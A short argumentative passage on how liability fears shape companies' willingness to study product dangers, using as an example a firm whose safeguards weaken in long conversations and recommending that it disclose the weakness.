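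A company that studies a danger and promptly acts on the results has fairly little to fear from punitive damages, because it hasn't deliberately failed to avoid the danger. The risk is much greater if it ignores the results. Fear of lawsuits should therefore discourage studies mainly at companies that don't intend to act on the findings. It may also discourage them at an honest company that can't yet fix the problem, such as one that knows its safeguards weaken in long conversations but doesn't know how to prevent it. That company could protect itself and its customers by telling them about the weakness while it works on a solution.
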